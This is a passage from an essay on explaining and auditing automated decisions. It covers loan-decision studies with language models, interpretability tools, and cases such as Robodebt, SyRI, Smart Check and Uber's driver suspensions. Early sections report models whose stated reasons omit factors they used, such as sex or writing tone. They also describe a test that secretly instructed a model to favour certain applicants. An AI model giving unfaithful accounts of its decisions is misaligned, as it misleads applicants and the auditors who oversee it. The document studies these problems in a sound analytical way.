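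Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 points, and usually did not give sex as a reason. Two also favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, so some of these may be fair, but an applicant would want to know that her writing style counted.

These effects are small, and most decisions did not depend on them. The rewriting may also have changed more than the researchers intended, although they discarded 42% of the suggested facts for that reason. When they secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, their method detected 85% of the planted biases, but it can only detect factors that a person or a model has suggested testing.

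A refused applicant cannot tell that the model approved someone else with the same debts.

### Reading a model's internals

If a model's own account is unreliable, an obvious alternative is to examine its computation directly. This has become more pressing as models do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

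For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that a complete account has proven difficult and that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes.

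Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if this is right, a list of what each neuron responds to would not tell a loan applicant how a great many neurons together produced the decision to refuse her loan.

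The approach that Lindsey finds tractable is to translate a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how one such tool works. At each point in a text, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers, called an activation. One copy of the model turns this list into a short description in words. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, so nobody has to know in advance what the numbers mean. The measure of success is

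1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. The tools in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8, so even an entirely true description would leave out part of what the model represents.

The descriptions can reveal real causes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The researchers also tested a description by editing it. While the model was writing a rhyme, its activity seemed to contain a plan to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to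 one about a mouse, converted the change back into numbers and fed it into the model. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

But some claims in the descriptions are demonstrably false. The descriptions usually get the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. Training does not directly penalise these errors, because it rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words.

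An investigator who can follow up each lead can use descriptions like these. A bank could not put them in a refusal letter, because a description that correctly reported a concern about missed payments might include a made-up month. Lindsey likewise considers such tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also require access to the model's activations, which an operator renting a closed model over the internet does not normally have.

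### Explanations that somebody can check

Nobody can yet fully verify an account of what went on inside a large language model. But people can verify many claims about what a system would have done in other circumstances, and those are often more useful to an affected person. Such a claim has to be specific enough to be proved false, which "Late payments were an important factor" hardly is. An independent tester could check "With no late payments you would have scored 47" by running the model, as long as the operator has kept the version that made the decision and allows the test.

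| System that made the decision | What an outsider with access can check now |
|---|---|
| Readable formula or list of rules | The whole calculation |
| Opaque model on tabular data | Any counterfactual claim, with one run; sensitivity to an input, with many |
| Language model | Counterfactual claims, by repeated runs; its account of its own reasoning only in part |

Auditors need to run a language model repeatedly because it can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model approves an applicant's real file in 2 runs out of 10, and approves it in 9 out of 10 when her credit use is lower. An auditor who runs each version once has only a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of seeing a refusal followed by an approval. To explain the decision honestly, the bank would have to tell her that lower credit use would have raised her chance of approval from 20% to 90%, and that her refusal was partly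 a matter of luck. If the bank is unwilling to tell her that, it has a good reason not to let the model decide.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much this inconsistency limits explanations of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. Someone who knew the model's most likely answer to every question could have scored only 78% on their test. The model's own explanations scored 36%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

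A language model can also propose the counterfactual itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests such proposals by making the suggested change and checking whether the model's answer flips. It also measures the size of the change, because telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with ten times her income does not help her. Earlier research that Arcuschin and colleagues cite found that language models were unreliable at proposing counterfactuals, with some proposals changing too much and others too little. An operator can run each proposal through the model before sending it and discard any that don't flip the answer.

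An explanation is easiest to check when a simpler model makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter to the applicant. An ordinary program can then compare each reason in the letter with the scoring record and catch any invented ones before the applicant reads them.

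## What stopped faulty systems in practice

A refusal letter can match the scoring record exactly and still be wrong because the scoring rule is wrong. Australia's government applied such a rule to welfare recipients for more than four years, although it could be explained in two sentences and critics did so early on. The case shows how little an explanation can achieve when the operator does not want to change anything.

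### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used the averaging system that Vredenburgh cites, which became known as Robodebt, to look for people whose benefits it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system averaged the income in a person's tax records over the fortnights under review and compared the result with what the person had reported for each one. People had to explain any difference, and the government claimed a debt from anyone who didn't supply enough information.

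Take again the fruit picker who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and lives on benefits for the second half. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
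| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$150 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$450 |

The system would calculate an overpayment of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although this person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The error is easy to overlook because the yearly income total is right. Averaging gives the right debt only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry points out on Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, since the tax year and the academic year don't line up.

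The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from their tax refunds and bank accounts.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it for almost three more years. The government also had legal advice that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. Beach thinks the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017, if not already in March 2015.

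People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which rejected averaging in numerous decisions. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt and left the rule in place, so debts that nobody appealed still stood. The tribunal did not normally publish its first-tier decisions on social security, so people could not learn from other people's successful appeals. The Federal Court said that many recipients were poorly equipped to understand or challenge the debts.

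The Ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about the government, could look at the whole scheme but depended on what the departments disclosed. In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Another had misled a second department in 2015, while that department was preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated. Like the refused loan applicant, the Ombudsman had to rely on the operator's own account, but in this case the public lost its main independent check on the scheme.

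The scheme ended when the government had to defend it in court. Deanna Amato, a former student supported by a legal aid organisation, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was invalid. That month it also announced that it would stop claiming debts based solely on averaged income, and lawyers filed a class action. The years of criticism had not stopped the scheme, though they may have helped bring about these lawsuits.

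The class action also shows how much compulsory access to documents can matter. When the court approved a first settlement of A$112 million in 2021, on top of refunds, it saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The claimants used the new evidence to add an allegation of misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of power. In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement with a further A$475 million in compensation.

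The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Albanese, then prime minister, quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In its list of recommendations (2023), the commission asked for plain-language explanations of automated decisions, a clear path to review, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. But only two of the 57 recommendations come from the chapter on automated decisions. Many of the others concern how officials obtain legal advice, respond to tribunal decisions and answer the Ombudsman.

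Supporters of a right to explanation can reply that most recipients never got a clear explanation. A letter saying "we assumed you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight" would have told the person in the example exactly what to dispute. That is a good reason to send such letters, which would probably have led to more successful appeals, and the government might have given up sooner if appeals had become expensive. But the government understood the rule better than any recipient did, and this did not lead it to stop.

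### Two Dutch fraud systems

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined personal data from different public bodies to pick out people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The authorities used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. They did not tell residents that the system had analysed their data, and they kept the risk model secret, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew it.

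Residents who did not know about a risk report could not appeal against it, so civil rights groups and a trade union sued the state over the law that authorised SyRI. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that this law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found the law "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had not shown the model even to the court, so the judges could not check the state's claims about how SyRI worked or whether it discriminated against people in poor areas.

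The court counted the secrecy against the state, holding that a state which interferes with people's private lives on this scale must let somebody check what it is doing. It did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or that it had harmed a particular person. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended without any public account of how it chose people.

Of these cases, SyRI therefore best supports the demand for transparency. It supports letting outsiders check the system more than giving individuals explanations, though the judges also worried that people could not defend themselves against a risk report. The state might have at least partly satisfied the judges by letting an independent examiner inspect the model and telling people about risk reports on them.

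Secrecy and a harsh rule both contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. For years, the tax authority accused parents of fraud over minor paperwork mistakes and generally reclaimed the whole benefit, even if only part of it was in doubt. If a parent received 10,000 euros towards childcare but could prove paying only 900 of the 1,000 euros they had to contribute, the authority could reclaim all 10,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into difficulty, and many lost their savings or their homes.

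From 2013, a self-learning risk model helped choose which applications staff should check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who checked high-risk applications received no information about why the model had selected each one.

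If a faithful explanation had shown staff or parents that nationality contributed to a high score, somebody could have objected years earlier. But it would not have changed the all-or-nothing rule, which caused much of the financial damage and which officials applied without using the model.

The parents could go to court, but for years, until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court upheld the rule. The court had full power to intervene, but its judges accepted the authority's reading of the law. In 2017 the Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of parents, but the practice continued. Pressure from parents and their lawyers, journalists, and a few persistent members of parliament finally brought change. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following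 month.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to learn from these failures when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for closer investigation. The city did much of what critics of automated systems recommend. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a detailed account of the project in June 2025, after the city gave them access to the model and its test results.

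The city chose a readable type of model called an explainable boosting machine. It gives each fact about an applicant its own curve, so staff can see how many points that fact adds or subtracts. The model used 15 facts and left out nationality. The developers trained it on the results of earlier investigations, then tested whether it wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

The test showed that applicants with a migration background were more likely to be flagged by mistake, even though the model had no data on their nationality. The developers gave some training cases more weight and others less, which removed most of the difference on the old data.

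The city also consulted the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits. The council opposed the project and questioned whether the city should treat applicants as suspects at all. Its role was advisory, and the city went ahead.

In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on real applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, so the correction had not carried over from the old data to new applicants. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it in November 2023.

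Of these steps, the live trial seems to have mattered most. The readable model let the developers see how each fact affected the score, but people discovered the new bias by comparing outcomes, not by reading the model. That comparison would have worked equally well on an opaque model. The test on old data found a real fault, but it also gave the city false confidence in the repair.

It is harder to judge how much the consultation contributed. It did not prevent the trial, but the council's opposition probably made it more difficult for the city to continue with a disappointing model. The council had also asked whether the city should use such a system at all, a question no bias test could answer. If the trial had gone well, the city might have kept Smart Check over the council's objections.

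Amsterdam could also stop easily because it had not yet reorganised its welfare department around the model or promised savings from it. The Australian government had presented Robodebt as a budget measure, so stopping the scheme meant giving up money it had counted on. Stopping Smart Check does not show that the old process was fair, however, since the city returned the selection to caseworkers, whose decisions may also be biased.

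### Uber's drivers

Uber monitored its drivers' trips and customer ratings. It could suspend a driver's account if its software flagged the driver as having taken a detour to raise the fare or accepted a trip without meaning to complete it. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that drivers with low ratings could also lose their accounts permanently.

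On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for such suspensions between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. The authority concluded that no human had taken part in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL.

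Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. It also calls the fine disproportionate, on the grounds that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the fine is only about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, or roughly a week's revenue.

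The case began in 2020, when a French human rights organisation complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, had helped French drivers request data about the decisions affecting their work, and Sterling reports that this eventually led to the investigation. The right to information worked here as its defenders hope, but only because organisations collected the requests and a regulator could act on the result. The case took six years. The regulator says Uber has stopped the practice. If the violations ended in 2022, the fine can hardly have stopped them, but the complaint and the investigation may have.

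Other drivers went to court in Amsterdam themselves, and in April 2021 the court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers it had dismissed (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The remedy was quick, but it is weak evidence of how courts will judge such systems, because the court ruled by default after Uber did not defend the case.

In 2023, a dispute over drivers Uber had removed for alleged fraud reached the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had investigated every case by hand, but WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) reports that nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The judges also had no example of the team contacting a driver between the first warning and the final decision.

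The appeal judges concluded that Uber had not shown the human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", although a lower court had accepted it as genuine. According to Fountain Court (2023), whose author had advised the drivers' lawyer, the judges also rejected the argument that trade secrets and the risk of evasion justified withholding how the fraud detection worked. They considered total secrecy disproportionate given the harm that unexplained dismissals do.

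Even after the drivers had won a right to an explanation, Uber did not fully comply with the order to give them information. In October 2023 a court therefore ordered it to pay them 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported in *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023).

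These cases concern suspensions, where a driver can ask for the account back. De Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* describes a newer collective claim that Uber also breaks the ban when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates trips. A driver who was never offered a trip may not know there was anything to contest.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

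The usual safeguard against faulty automated decisions is to have a person check them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or recommend this. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty software because a person will supposedly catch its errors. If something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the employee who approved the output.

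Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the software at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review this evidence before the agency could start using the software. Amsterdam's trial came fairly close to this, but Uber could not produce such evidence even when defending itself in court.

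Green relied largely on laboratory studies. Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer but somewhat more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that if the county had relied on the software alone, the gap between the rates at which Black and white children's cases were selected for investigation would have been 20%. With workers making the decisions, it was 9%.

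The hotline workers had heard the call, which gave them information the software lacked. Uber's reviewers in Kraków had not heard from the driver, who could have told them that the "detour" was due to a closed road. Reviewers who see only the data behind a flag can spot errors in that data but will otherwise tend to agree with the software.

Professional experience is not enough to stop a faulty system. In an experiment reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed recommendations from a discriminatory system as readily as those from a fair one. Discrimination is difficult to notice one file at a time, so detecting it is a task for an auditor who can compare many files.

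How often reviewers catch errors in everyday use is mostly unknown. Operators can most easily report the share of decisions that reviewers reverse, but this does not show how many errors reviewers miss. If a platform's software blocks 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reverse 20 of the blocks, the reversal rate is 2%, but at least 80 accounts remain wrongly blocked.

| | Blocks reversed | Wrong blocks corrected | Wrong blocks left in place |
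|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who choose at random | 20 | 2 on average | 98 |
| Reviewers whose reversals are all correct | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Both groups reverse 2% of the blocks, but the careful reviewers correct ten times as many errors, and even they leave 80 people wrongly blocked. To measure the difference, the platform would have to add cases where it already knows the right answer, or have a second team investigate a random sample from scratch.

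In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch data protection authority said that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when necessary, according to PPC Land. This is necessary, but the tests above would still be needed to show that reviewers overrule the software in the right cases. In a survey the authority published in 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had the right to ask for a reviewer, so many people would also have to learn about it.

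### Comparing the cases

| System | What people could know | Who could challenge it | What stopped or changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | The averaging rule, which critics had explained by the end of 2016 | Individuals at a tribunal; later, claimants in federal court | The government's concession in a test case in 2019 |
| SyRI | The law and the kinds of data, but not the model | Civil rights groups and a trade union | A court ruling in 2020 |
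| Childcare benefits | Very little; parents often got no usable reasons | Parents in court, mostly without success until 2019 | Press and parliamentary pressure, and a change of course by the highest administrative court |
| Smart Check | The type of model, its inputs and its test results | A council of benefit recipients, which could only advise | The city's own decision after a live trial |
| Uber suspensions | Little beyond the alleged fraud or low rating | Drivers in court; organisations through regulators | Court orders on disclosure; Uber stopped the automated suspensions before the fine, which is under appeal |

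Robodebt is a counterexample to the claim that a faulty system will be corrected once people understand it. It also shows that a readable rule can be badly wrong, which Rudin never denied. SyRI and Uber support a more limited argument for transparency, that courts treat secrecy as a wrong in itself and that information gives people evidence for a lawsuit or complaint. Smart Check supports testing on real cases, if the operator is willing to accept a bad result.

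Only somebody with the power to end a system can end it, so the last column would look much the same whatever role explanations had played. It therefore can't show that explanations don't matter. It is more useful to compare people who held similar powers. The Dutch administrative court could have helped the parents years before it did, and the Australian government could have stopped Robodebt at any time. A legal defeat, or the prospect of one, and public evidence of harm changed their behaviour.

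The five cases also cannot show how often explanations work, because they are not a random sample. When an explanation leads a bank to remove somebody else's late payments from an applicant's file, there is no judgment or inquiry report to study. Suppose 100 operators run faulty systems, and explanations lead 90 of them to correct the fault after the first complaints, while the other ten end up in court or in the newspapers. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that explanations never work, although they had worked in the other 90.

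The selection of cases can also leave out failures that stay secret. A fraud model that wrongly singles out people does not cause a scandal if they never learn of it. Four of the five cases are Dutch, and the Netherlands has active courts, journalists and campaign groups that expose such systems. Countries without them may have more faulty systems but fewer known scandals.
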